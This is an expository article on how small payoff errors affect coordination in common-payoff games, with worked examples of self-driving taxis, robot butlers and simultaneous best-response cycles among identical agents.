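# Payoff perturbation in common-payoff games: how small errors in a shared reward can break coordination

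## Teams that share one payoff, and how that payoff can be perturbed

In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same payoff at every outcome. The agents choose separately, but their interests don't conflict. Economists also call these identical-interest games or team games. A payoff perturbation is a small change to the agents' payoffs. It can make their payoffs differ slightly at the same outcome, and agents that act on these payoffs may no longer work well together.

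*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work, and each taxi has to pick a group without knowing what the other will pick. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups, because both trips happen, and 1 if they serve the same group, because only one trip happens.

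The study of such teams began in economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, singled out the team as "a particularly simple form of organization", and he and Roy Radner developed the theory in their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*. Perturbation of the shared payoff was studied first in a workshop paper, *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021), where the agents are two children dividing up the laundry and the washing-up, and then in the 2022 conference paper with the taxis.

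Team theory was mostly about information. In the team model described in Groves's 1973 article *Incentives in Teams*, the members share one objective but know different things, and they must choose good rules for observing, communicating and deciding. Engineers now build teams of this kind. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give warehouse robots and cloud-resource scheduling as cases where learning agents share one reward.

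### Strategies and equilibria

In a common-payoff game, each agent has a finite set of actions, and one function $u$ gives the payoff that all agents share for each combination of actions. An agent can also use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The actions it may choose are its support. When agents randomise, we compare expected payoffs (or expected utilities), where each outcome's payoff is weighted by its probability.

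For the taxis, let $p$ be the probability that Auto drives to work and $q$ the probability that Mobile does. The team gets 1 for certain and another 1 if the taxis split up, so the expected payoff is

$$U(p,q) = 1 + p(1-q) + q(1-p) = 1 + p + q - 2pq.$$

A best response is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected payoff, given what the others do. If Mobile always drives to work, $q=1$ and the formula reduces to $2-p$, so Auto's best response is $p=0$, which means always driving home. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent gains by deviating alone. "Auto home, Mobile work" is one, and so is the reverse. Both are strict, meaning that any deviation by one agent lowers the payoff; a taxi that switches groups cuts it from 2 to 1.

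Marschak and Radner pointed out that the best outcome in a common-payoff game is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by deviating, the whole team would gain, and the outcome would not have been the best. Every such game therefore has at least one equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara contain a three-by-three common-payoff game whose best outcome has a payoff of 9, but which has a second equilibrium with a payoff of only 4. A team at the second equilibrium stays there until both agents change their actions at the same time.

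Some of this carries over to games where the agents' payoffs differ. In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its action, the change in a single function, called the potential, equals that agent's gain. Suppose Auto received an extra payment that depended only on where Mobile went. Auto's payoff would no longer match Mobile's, but Auto's gain from switching actions would be the same as before, wherever Mobile went. Common-payoff games are the simplest potential games because the shared payoff is itself the potential.

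### The best the taxis can do with one strategy between them

Now suppose that both taxis must use the same strategy, so $p=q$. Such a pair of strategies is symmetric. The expected payoff becomes $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=1/2$. Each taxi then tosses a fair coin, they split up half the time, and the team gets 1.5 on average. This is the symmetric optimum, the highest expected payoff the team can reach when interchangeable agents must use the same strategy. With assigned roles, the taxis could get 2. If they used the same strategy without randomising, they would always pick the same group and get 1.

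The coin toss is also a Nash equilibrium, but a very weak one. When $q=1/2$, $p$ drops out of the formula and the team's expected payoff is 1.5 whatever Auto does, so every strategy is a best response for Auto. The payoff gap, the difference in expected payoff between an agent's best action and its second best, is zero. If Mobile's coin comes up "work" 51 percent of the time instead of 50, Auto's expected payoff is 1.51 from driving home and 1.49 from driving to work, so driving home becomes its only best response.

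The symmetric optimum is an equilibrium in every common-payoff game, not only in this example. Emmons and colleagues proved that in any such game, a symmetric combination of strategies that no small symmetric change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could improve the payoff by switching to some action. Let that agent and all those interchangeable with it each switch to that action with a small probability $\delta$. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to $\delta$, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to $\delta^2$. When $\delta$ is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches. This small symmetric change therefore improves the team's payoff, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

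The converse is false. If each group is so large that it needs both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 when they don't. Having each taxi choose by flipping a fair coin is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst symmetric strategy.

A symmetric optimum can also be deterministic. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that get 1 if they all play action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays *b* while the other nine play *c*, and nothing otherwise. Without assigned roles, the robots can't reliably carry out the second plan. Even if each plays *b* with probability one tenth and *c* otherwise, exactly one plays *b* only about 39 percent of the time. The best shared strategy is for everyone to play *a*, and this equilibrium is strict because the payoff falls from 1 to 0 if any one robot deviates. In the taxi example, by contrast, one taxi can deviate from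 the coin toss without lowering the expected payoff.

Two taxis may be made to use the same strategy, even when different ones do better, often because the agents are copies. They run the same code, or they are neural networks with the same parameters, and nothing identifies one copy as the one that should drive home. Sometimes a designer has to write the strategy before knowing which agent will end up in which position. In cooperative reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a shared reward, training one set of parameters for the whole team is standard practice, according to Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*.

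Patil and colleagues tested a game in which two agents get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, which is the taxi game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. A shared policy without randomness must score 0, and the comparison methods in their experiment never did better than about 0.5, the level of random play. The score reached 1.0 when each agent could draw a random number and show it to the other, which gives the pair a ranking and therefore roles. This method needs a communication channel.

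Without one, the coin toss is a hard ceiling. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, derive it for any number of agents. If $N$ agents independently pick among $K$ targets, all using the same probabilities, the chance that they pick $N$ different targets is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right).$$

For two agents and two targets this is 1/2, which explains the taxis' 1.5. Two copies of one language model were also run on a task where a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it. Without sampling randomness, the pair never finished an episode. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the names didn't assign targets to either copy.

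Something similar may already happen on roads. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of autonomous vehicles from a single company blocking one another in narrow intersections and parking lots. They attribute this to the vehicles running identical strategies, which is a reasonable inference from the shared manufacturer.

Copies of some models do coordinate well. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested independent copies of thirteen language models in one-shot games without communication, telling each copy only that its counterparts ran the same model. In games that reward different choices, several of the smaller open-weight models came close to the worst possible joint result. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all types of game.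 Interchangeable copies could not beat it in the taxi game, but the experiment queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and copies that act on those labels can take different roles.

### What a perturbation is

Start from a common payoff $u$ and give each agent $i$ a payoff function of its own, $u'_i$. The result is a payoff perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ if

$$|u'_i(a) - u(a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every outcome } a.$$

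This means that no agent's payoff at any outcome changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The errors are otherwise unrestricted. They can be positive at some outcomes and negative at others, and they can differ between agents. If they are the same for all agents, the game still has a common payoff, but that payoff is slightly wrong. The bound $\varepsilon$ is in the same units as the payoff, so in the taxi game an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is a hundredth of a trip.

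All losses are still measured with the original $u$, because passengers care about whether a taxi turns up, not about the number in its software.

Emmons and colleagues name three sources of such errors. First, the model of the game may be wrong. For instance, it may treat two taxis as interchangeable when they are only nearly so, perhaps because Auto is parked a little closer to the people going home. Second, preferences can drift. The taxis may start with the same objective, and then one owner begins to care slightly more about battery wear. Third, errors can come from learning. If each taxi estimates the payoffs from its own past trips, the two estimates will almost never match exactly, and the same is true of any reward that trained systems learn from data.

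The simplest perturbation to work with is a tilt, which adds a small bonus to one of an agent's own actions. Suppose each taxi gets a bonus of 0.01 for driving home. Each cell below gives Auto's payoff first and Mobile's second.

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1.01, 1.01 | 2.01, 2.00 |
| **Auto drives to work** | 2.00, 2.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |

When the taxis split up, their payoffs now differ by a hundredth of a trip. Little else has changed, and the two good outcomes are still strict equilibria worth about 2. The game is also still a potential game. Adding 0.01 to the common payoff for each taxi that drives home gives a function that changes by exactly as much as a taxi's own payoff when only that taxi changes its action.

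It is no longer an equilibrium for both players to toss a coin, though. If Mobile tosses a fair coin, Auto now expects 1.51 from driving home (the average of 1.01 and 2.01) and 1.50 from driving to work, so Auto's only best response is to drive home. The same is true for Mobile if Auto tosses a coin. A bonus of a millionth would have had the same effect as a bonus of a hundredth, because the two choices previously had equal expected payoffs.

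How much of the original payoff does the team lose if one taxi acts on its new preference while the other keeps tossing its coin? In a simultaneous best response, every agent switches at once to a best response to the others' old strategies. How much does the team lose in that case, when both taxis drive home?

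## One agent updating alone: the loss is at most twice the error

If Auto drives home for its bonus of 0.01 while Mobile keeps tossing a fair coin, the team loses nothing, because the taxis still split up half the time and the expected payoff is still 1.5. In other games, a single agent acting on a slightly wrong payoff can lower the team's expected payoff, but never by more than twice the error.

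To see why, write $U$ for the team's expected payoff and $U'_i$ for agent $i$'s expected payoff after the perturbation. No outcome's payoff moves by more than $\varepsilon$, so no average over outcomes does either, and $U$ and $U'_i$ always lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Let $s_i$ be the agent's old strategy, $b_i$ its best response under the perturbed payoff, and $s_{-i}$ the strategies of the other agents, who stand still. Then

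$$U(b_i,s_{-i}) \;\ge\; U'_i(b_i,s_{-i})-\varepsilon \;\ge\; U'_i(s_i,s_{-i})-\varepsilon \;\ge\; U(s_i,s_{-i})-2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps each replace one payoff function with the other, which lowers the payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. The middle step holds because $b_i$ is a best response under $U'_i$. The argument works without symmetry, and the old strategies don't have to form an equilibrium.

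The factor of two is necessary. Suppose Auto drives home and Mobile drives to work, for a payoff of 2. Suppose also that the error lowers Auto's payoff at this outcome by slightly more than 0.5 and raises its payoff from joining Mobile by the same amount. Joining Mobile now looks slightly better to Auto, so it switches, and the team loses 1, which is just under twice the error. A tilt can cause a loss only half as large, because it raises the payoff of one action and leaves the others unchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one update lowers the taxis' payoff by at most 0.02 under any perturbation and by at most 0.01 under a tilt.

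Some large errors do no harm. If Auto gets an extra payment of 5 whenever Mobile drives to work, Auto's payoff is off by 5, but its choice stays the same because its own action doesn't affect the payment. For this reason, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo measured the distance between two games by how much an agent's gain from switching actions can differ between them. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the same measure, the maximum pairwise difference. Adding the payment of 5 moves the game a distance of zero, and a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves it at most $2\varepsilon$. This distance is also the most that the team can lose when one agent updates.

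### Why a locally best shared strategy is an equilibrium

Auto's switch didn't lower the team's expected payoff because the coin toss is an equilibrium. An agent that randomises at an equilibrium must get the same expected payoff from every action in its support, or it would do better to drop the worse ones. In a common-payoff game the agent's payoff is also the team's, so only a switch to an action outside the support can lower the team's expected payoff.

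Emmons and colleagues proved that a team of interchangeable agents sharing one strategy is at an equilibrium if that strategy is locally optimal, meaning that the payoff does not improve when every agent makes the same small change. No agent can then improve the payoff by changing its strategy alone, however large the change. Two agents are interchangeable if the payoffs stay the same under some renaming that puts one in the other's place.

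The agents don't have to be fully interchangeable. In one of the paper's examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink, and guests at each corner can reach every butler except the one diagonally opposite. The payoff from each group of guests is 0 without drink, 1 with drink only and 2 with both food and drink. The game stays the same if the square is rotated, but not if two neighbouring butlers are swapped. If all four must use the same strategy, the best one is to hold drink with probability $2-\sqrt2$, about 59 percent, which yields an average of 1.66 per group. If only opposite butlers must match, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which yields 2 per group. This arrangement and the best shared strategy are both equilibria.

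The proof weighs the gain when one agent switches to a better action against the possible loss when several do. If each of $n$ interchangeable agents switches with a small probability $r$, the chance that exactly one of them does so is

$$n\,r\,(1-r)^{n-1}.$$

A single switch brings the same average gain whichever agent makes it, because the agents are interchangeable and had the same strategy. If several agents switch at once, the team could lose far more than a single switch gains.

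Here is how the sum comes out for ten agents when a single switch gains 1 and several switches lose 100.

| Probability $r$ of switching | Exactly one switches | Two or more switch | Change in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.7% | 26.4% | −26.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 0.43% | −0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.99% | 0.0045% | +0.005 |

At $r=0.001$, a single switch is about 220 times as likely as two or more, so the expected gain outweighs the expected loss even when the loss is 100 times the gain. For any gain and loss, the same is true if $r$ is small enough, so no agent at a local optimum can have a better action to switch to.

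This proof works only if agents can move an arbitrarily small probability onto a single action. Emmons and colleagues point out that agents can't do this if they draw their actions from, for instance, a Gaussian distribution, so the proof does not apply directly to them.

For two agents there is a shorter route through calculus. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, write the payoffs as a symmetric matrix $A$. If both agents play their actions with probabilities $x$, the team gets $x^{\top}Ax$, and

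$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,x^{\top}Ax = 2(Ax)_i .$$

Here $(Ax)_i$ is the expected payoff of action $i$ against an agent that plays $x$. The slopes that a gradient method follows are therefore twice the payoffs that a single deviating agent would compare. At a stationary point, where no small shift of probability improves the payoff to first order, every action in use has the highest payoff available, which is the definition of an equilibrium. Conversely, every symmetric equilibrium is a stationary point. A minimum can be stationary, which is why the coin toss is still an equilibrium when each group needs both taxis.

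Emmons and colleagues conjectured that their results extend to symmetries that rename actions as well as agents. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved the link between stationary points and equilibria for such symmetries and any number of agents. In its example, two players each pick a colour. They get 10 if both pick red, 12 if both pick the same one of yellow, blue or green, and 0 if they pick different colours. The three 12-point colours are interchangeable, so a symmetric strategy gives them equal probabilities. If each player picks red with probability $x$, the expected payoff is $10x^2+4(1-x)^2$.

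The expected payoff has two local maxima. At $x=1$ both players always pick red and get 10, while at $x=0$ they choose at random among the other three colours and get 4 on average. Both are equilibria, so neither player can gain by deviating alone, even at the worse one, $x=0$. A gradient method that starts with $x$ below 2/7 climbs to $x=0$.

Suppose engineers use a gradient method to train one policy for all the agents until it reaches a symmetric local optimum. Emmons and colleagues note that, by the theorem, training a single copy further can't raise the common payoff. To raise it, the engineers have to change at least two agents.

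### Small errors in payoffs and strategies

After a perturbation, the old strategies may no longer be an exact equilibrium, but they are still close to one. An $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. Emmons and colleagues show that a locally optimal symmetric combination is a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium after any perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. This is because no agent could gain by deviating alone before the perturbation, and the perturbation changes the difference between two expected payoffs by at most $2\varepsilon$.

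They call this a generic observation about Nash equilibria, and it predates their paper. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that if the payoffs of two games differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$, any $\varepsilon_1$-equilibrium of one is a $(2\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1)$-equilibrium of the other.

This bound limits an agent's gain in its own perturbed payoff, whereas the first bound in this section limits the team's loss in the original payoff. In the tilted taxi game, Auto expects 1.505 from tossing its coin and 1.51 from driving home, a gain of 0.005, well under the limit of 0.02. The worst error of size 0.01 would also lower Auto's payoff from driving to work by 0.01. Driving home would then gain 0.01, which is still only half the limit because the coin already sends Auto home half the time.

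Researchers also use this bound when they estimate a game's payoffs from simulations. A lemma in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) shows that a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the true one, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest estimation error. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives the number of samples needed for a given $\varepsilon$. Suppose the payoffs observed on single trips vary between 0 and 2, and we want the estimates of both taxis' payoffs for all four outcomes to be within 0.01 of the truth with 95 percent probability. The survey's simplest formula then requires about 115,000 trips per outcome, and halving the error takes four times as many.

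These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss is often much smaller. In an auction example in the survey, 20 samples per outcome guaranteed only that the payoff errors were below about 5.6. Yet at the equilibrium of the estimated game, the most anyone could gain in the true game by changing strategy alone was 0.01. That result was partly luck, since resampling the data suggested an average of 0.24.

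The strategies can also be slightly wrong. A training run may stop just short of the optimum, or a coin may be a little biased. Emmons and colleagues measure this error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the agents' strategies are within $\delta$ of a symmetric local optimum, the most that an agent can gain by deviating is

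$$4\delta\,\max_{a}|u(a)|.$$

The strategy error changes the agent's expected payoff by at most $2\delta\max|u|$, whether or not the agent deviates.

Suppose Mobile's coin comes up "work" 51 percent of the time, so that $\delta=0.01$. The largest payoff is 2, so the bound is 0.08, but Auto can gain only 0.01 by always driving home. Much of this gap comes from where zero is on the payoff scale. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff changes nobody's choices, but it reduces the largest absolute payoff to 0.5 and the bound to 0.02. It makes sense to centre the payoffs this way before using the formula.

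### When the error changes nothing

If every agent's payoff gap is larger than $2\varepsilon$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ does not change any agent's best response. The error can lower the best action's expected payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise any other action's by at most $\varepsilon$, so the gap shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon$ and stays positive. Agents that were already playing their best actions have no reason to switch, whether they update one at a time or all at once.

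When the taxis have assigned roles, with Auto driving home and Mobile driving to work, each has a payoff gap of 1. An error of 0.01 removes at most 0.02 of that gap, and the error would have to reach 0.5 before either taxi might switch. The ten robots that all play *a* also have a gap of 1, so the same threshold applies to them.

The coin toss has no margin, and neither does any other equilibrium at which some agent randomises, because that agent's best actions are tied. An equilibrium without randomising can also have no margin. Emmons and colleagues give a two-agent game in which the payoff is 1 whenever at least one agent plays *a*. If neither does, the payoff is slightly above 1 when one plays *b* and the other *c*, and −10 when they match. The best shared strategy is for both to play *a*, without randomising. But while one agent plays *a*, the other gets 1 whatever it does, so its payoff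 gap is zero and an arbitrarily small perturbation can change its action.

### Where the agents go next

Outside the safe zone, the $2\varepsilon$ bound limits how much an agent can gain by changing its strategy, but it does not determine which strategy the agent switches to. The tilted taxi game has an exact equilibrium very close to the old coin toss, with each taxi driving home 50.5 percent of the time. But a taxi that best-responds to a fair coin drives home every time, for a gain of 0.005 of a trip.

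After a small change to the payoffs, there may be no equilibrium of the same kind nearby. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) notes that such changes can add or remove equilibria. For example, if all outcomes are worth the same, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, but a bonus of one millionth for one of each agent's actions removes all but one. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) studies a different kind of perturbation, which forces agents to give every action at least a small probability. It constructs potential games where the perturbed game has an equilibrium far from every equilibrium of the original, unless that minimum probability is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game.

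All of these bounds also allow only one agent to deviate at a time. Emmons and colleagues warned in their workshop paper that a Nash equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be stable when several agents deviate. If Auto moves first and Mobile then responds to what Auto is now doing, Mobile drives to work and the team gets 2. In other games, small losses can add up over a long series of such updates. If both taxis respond to the old coin tosses at the same time, the $2\varepsilon$ limit on the loss no longer applies, because its derivation held the other agent's strategy fixed.

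## All agents updating at once: a vanishing error and a fixed loss

When both taxis toss fair coins, the expected payoff is 1.5, and each taxi does equally well by driving to work or driving home. Giving each taxi a bonus of $\varepsilon$ for driving to work breaks this tie and makes driving to work its only best response. (A bonus for driving home would have the same effect.) If both taxis switch to driving to work at the same time, nobody takes the other group home, and the common payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

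The team loses half a trip whatever the size of the bonus, whether it is a tenth of a trip or a billionth. But with a bonus of exactly zero, the taxis have no reason to stop tossing their coins, and the team loses nothing if they carry on.

The formula for the expected payoff makes the cause easier to see if we rearrange it:

$$U(p,q) = \tfrac32 - 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

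Each bracket measures how far one taxi has moved from a fair coin toss. If only one taxi moves, the other bracket is zero and the payoff stays at 1.5. If both move towards work, or both towards home, the product is positive and the payoff drops. If they move in opposite directions, the payoff rises, to at most 2. The fair coin toss is therefore a saddle point of the payoff.

None of this violates the $2\varepsilon$ bound for a single update. With two agents, the total change splits into three parts:

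$$U(b_1,b_2)-U(s_1,s_2) = \big[U(b_1,s_2)-U(s_1,s_2)\big] + \big[U(s_1,b_2)-U(s_1,s_2)\big] + I.$$

Each bracket is the effect that one agent's switch would have had alone, and neither can be worse than $-2\varepsilon$. The last term, $I$, is the interaction, the extra effect of both agents switching together. Neither agent takes it into account, because each assumes the other won't switch. The interaction need not shrink with $\varepsilon$. For the taxis, both brackets are zero and $I$ is $-0.5$.

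### Why the taxis never recover

Emmons and colleagues call this way of updating the simultaneous best response dynamic. They used it for a single update, but the taxis could keep responding to each other.

| Round | Auto | Mobile | Common payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tosses a coin | tosses a coin | 1.5 |
| 1 | work | work | 1 |
| 2 | home | home | 1 |
| 3 | work | work | 1 |

After round 1, Auto sees Mobile driving to work. Driving home would now be worth 2 to Auto and driving to work only $1+\varepsilon$, so Auto switches to home. Mobile switches for the same reason, so both end up at the other group. The bonus no longer matters much, because each taxi sees a payoff gap of nearly 1. They alternate between the two bad outcomes forever.

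If the taxis take turns from the start, they split up and get 2, and neither has a reason to move after that. The bonus that earlier lowered the team's total by half a trip now raises it by the same amount.

*Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes a cycle like this among five players who all respond at once, and calls such behaviour "well known, even in potential games". *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) gives newer evidence that these cycles are typical. It studies games with randomly drawn payoffs that are the same for every player up to a constant, which makes them effectively common-payoff games. With two players and enough actions, simultaneous best responses almost always end in a cycle of length two. The paper's bound puts the chance of reaching the cycle within about 16 rounds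 at 99 percent.

Part of their proof explains the taxis' behaviour. Auto chooses its action in round 1 in response to Mobile's action in round 0, Mobile chooses in round 2 in response to Auto's action in round 1, and so on. This chain of choices is the same as if the two took turns. A second chain starts with Mobile's choice in round 1 and runs alongside the first. Each chain climbs until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, but in any given round the team plays one action from each chain. In the taxi game, the first chain settles on "Auto work, Mobile home" and the second on "Auto home, Mobile work", so the taxis never play either equilibrium, although both are worth 2.

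Simultaneous updating seems to work better with three or more players. In simulations of 1,000 three-player games with 50 actions each, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous best responses usually reached an equilibrium, and a smaller test with four players gave the same result. This has not yet been proved, and it doesn't help identical copies. If interchangeable agents start with the same strategy and receive the same tilt, they all compute the same best response, so any number of them will keep using the same strategy as each other, even when the team needs them to split up.

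*Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1997) studies players who respond to the average of their opponent's last $k$ actions in games where two players must match. The taxi game becomes one of these if we relabel one taxi's actions. With $k=1$, which is the simultaneous best response dynamic, players who start out of step can fail to match for ever in every such game. The taxis can also fail for ever with $k=3$. If both have driven to work three times, each sees mostly "work" for two more rounds and drives home twice, then sees mostly "home" and drives to work twice, and so on, so they are always in the same place. Sela and Herreiner proved that players who remember every round almost surely coordinate in almost all of these games. The exceptions are games as symmetrical as the taxi game, and even there players usually coordinate if they sometimes reach an exact tie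 and break it at random.

Someone who counted each taxi's trips separately might not notice the problem. In the cycle, each taxi drives to work exactly half the time, as it did with the coin, but the team gets 1 per round instead of 1.5. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, objected for this reason to earlier work that counted players as having learned a mixed equilibrium once their long-run frequencies matched it, even if their actions were closely correlated from round to round.

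The endless cycle assumes agents that can compute a best response but don't notice that the other taxi keeps doing the same thing. Fudenberg and Kreps acknowledged a similar problem in their own model, where players meet the same opponents repeatedly but look only one round ahead, calling this "a fairly unsavory combination". The loss in round 1 doesn't depend on this assumption, because the taxis have no history to learn from yet. Turn-taking also requires someone to decide who goes first, and interchangeable copies have no obvious way of deciding that.

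### The worst-case loss in any common-payoff game

The one-step loss generalises. Let $s$ be any Nash equilibrium of a common-payoff game, and let $B_i$ be the set of agent $i$'s actions that are best responses to the others' strategies. This set includes every action in the agent's support and may include other actions that tie with them.

Now pick one action $b_i$ from each agent's set and give that agent a bonus of $\varepsilon$ for playing it. The action was already tied for best, so any bonus above zero makes it the agent's only best response. When all the agents switch at once, they arrive at the outcome $b=(b_1,\dots,b_n)$. An arbitrarily small perturbation can therefore send the team to any combination of these actions, including the worst one, and the worst-case loss is

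$$L(s) = U(s) - \min_{b\,\in\,B_1\times\cdots\times B_n} u(b).$$

This formula does not contain $\varepsilon$. It is exact as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than half the payoff gap between each agent's tied actions and its next best one, because then no other action can become a best response. Larger errors may make worse actions best responses, which can increase the worst-case loss but not reduce it.

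$L(s)$ is positive if the agents randomise and the payoff depends on how their choices turn out. The expected payoff $U(s)$ is an average of $u$ over the combinations of actions in the agents' supports, each with positive probability. If those payoffs aren't all equal, at least one combination has a payoff below $U(s)$. Every action in that combination is a best response, so the minimum in the formula is also below $U(s)$, which makes $L(s)$ positive.

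A loss also needs at least two agents with tied actions. If only one agent has tied actions, it can switch among them while the others keep theirs the same, and by definition the payoff doesn't change.

Here is the worst case for several games. In the first three rows the agents randomise, and in the last two they don't.

| Game and starting strategy | Expected payoff before | Worst outcome | Loss |
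|---|---|---|---|
| Two taxis tossing coins | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four butlers, best shared strategy (per group) | 1.66 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Two robots and one resource, best shared strategy | 5.04 | 4 | 1.04 |
| Two agents with actions *a*, *b* and *c*, both playing *a* | 1 | −10 | 11 |
| Ten robots all playing *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the four butlers is indifferent between holding food and holding drink, so a tiny bonus for holding food makes all four hold food. No group then gets a drink, and the payoff falls to 0.

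The game in the third row comes from Emmons and colleagues. Two robots want a resource that only one can use. Each robot privately has either high or low need, with equal probability. The resource is worth 6 to the team if a robot with high need gets it and 4 if a robot with low need does. Each robot can be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared strategy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when need is high.

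That strategy is worth about 5.04. The paper gives 4.28, which must be an arithmetic slip, since two robots that are always cautious get 5. A robot with high need is indifferent between its two actions, so the direction of an error in the reward matters far more here than its size. A tiny bonus for caution makes both robots always cautious, and the team loses only 0.04. A tiny bonus for aggression makes both grab the resource whenever their need is high, so they destroy it a quarter of the time and the expected payoff falls to 4.

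An error can even help. If Auto gets a tiny bonus for driving home and Mobile a tiny bonus for driving to work, one simultaneous update raises the taxis' payoff from 1.5 to 2. $L(s)$ is therefore the worst-case loss, and how often errors cause it depends on where they come from. Emmons and colleagues computed this worst case for randomly drawn games whose best shared strategy involves randomising, and found an average loss of more than half the expected payoff.

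### Which shared strategies survive joint changes

Emmons and colleagues also proved that, in a non-degenerate game, a symmetric local optimum is stable if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that no agent randomises. Stable here means that the strategy is still a local optimum when each agent can make a different small change.

A game is non-degenerate if it has no equilibrium of either of two kinds. The first is a deterministic equilibrium at which two or more agents are indifferent between their action and another. The second is a mixed equilibrium at which the randomising makes no difference, because every combination of actions in the supports gives the same payoff. Games whose payoffs come from a continuous random draw, like those that Emmons and colleagues tested, are almost never degenerate.

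The deterministic half of the proof again relies on small probabilities. If each agent moves only a little probability to another action, two agents are far less likely to deviate together than either is to deviate alone. A lone deviation never raises the shared payoff, because the starting point is an equilibrium, and it lowers the payoff no matter which agent deviates, with at most one exception. Any joint deviation that raises the payoff therefore includes at least one agent whose lone deviation lowers it. When the probabilities are small enough, the losses from lone deviations outweigh the gains from joint ones.

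For example, the ten robots that all play *a* would get slightly more than 1 if one played *b* and the other nine played *c*. If one robot moves 1 percent of its probability to *b* and the others each move 1 percent to *c*, the chance that all ten carry out the better plan is $10^{-20}$, but the chance that at least one abandons *a* is 9.6 percent. The expected payoff drops to about 0.904.

If the agents randomise, a single agent can shift probability among the actions in its support without changing the payoff, since those actions are all tied. In some games, two or three agents can also do this together without any effect. But in a non-degenerate game the payoff depends on the agents' combined choices, so some smallest group can change it by shifting jointly. At least one of that group's joint shifts raises the payoff, because the original payoff is an average over what the group might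 do. If each member moves a small probability $\delta$ towards its part of that shift, all smaller groups contribute nothing, and the payoff rises by a tiny amount equal to the whole group's gain times $\delta^k$, where $k$ is the number of members.

For the taxis, the smallest group is the pair. If Auto drives to work 51 percent of the time and Mobile 49 percent, the expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.5002, so the coin toss is not a local optimum once the taxis can use different probabilities. If both drive to work 51 percent of the time, the expected payoff falls to 1.4998.

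The fourth game in the table shows why the theorem excludes degenerate games. Its payoffs are as follows, with $\eta$ a small positive number.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ***b*** | 1 | −10 | $1+\eta$ |
| ***c*** | 1 | $1+\eta$ | −10 |

Both agents playing *a* is the best shared strategy, but it leaves each agent indifferent among all three actions. If one agent moves probability $\delta$ from *a* to *b* and the other moves $\delta$ from *a* to *c*, the expected payoff rises by $\delta^2\eta$. So this deterministic optimum is not a local optimum when both agents change their strategies. A tiny bonus for *b* also makes both agents switch to *b*, where they get −10.

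The theorem concerns small changes of strategy and doesn't directly address errors in the payoff, but the loss formula divides non-degenerate games in the same way. At a deterministic equilibrium in such a game, at most one agent has a tie, so $L(s)$ is zero. At a mixed equilibrium, the payoffs vary over the supports, so $L(s)$ is positive. So if a shared strategy survives small joint changes, a small enough payoff error also can't cause a loss by moving the team away from it.

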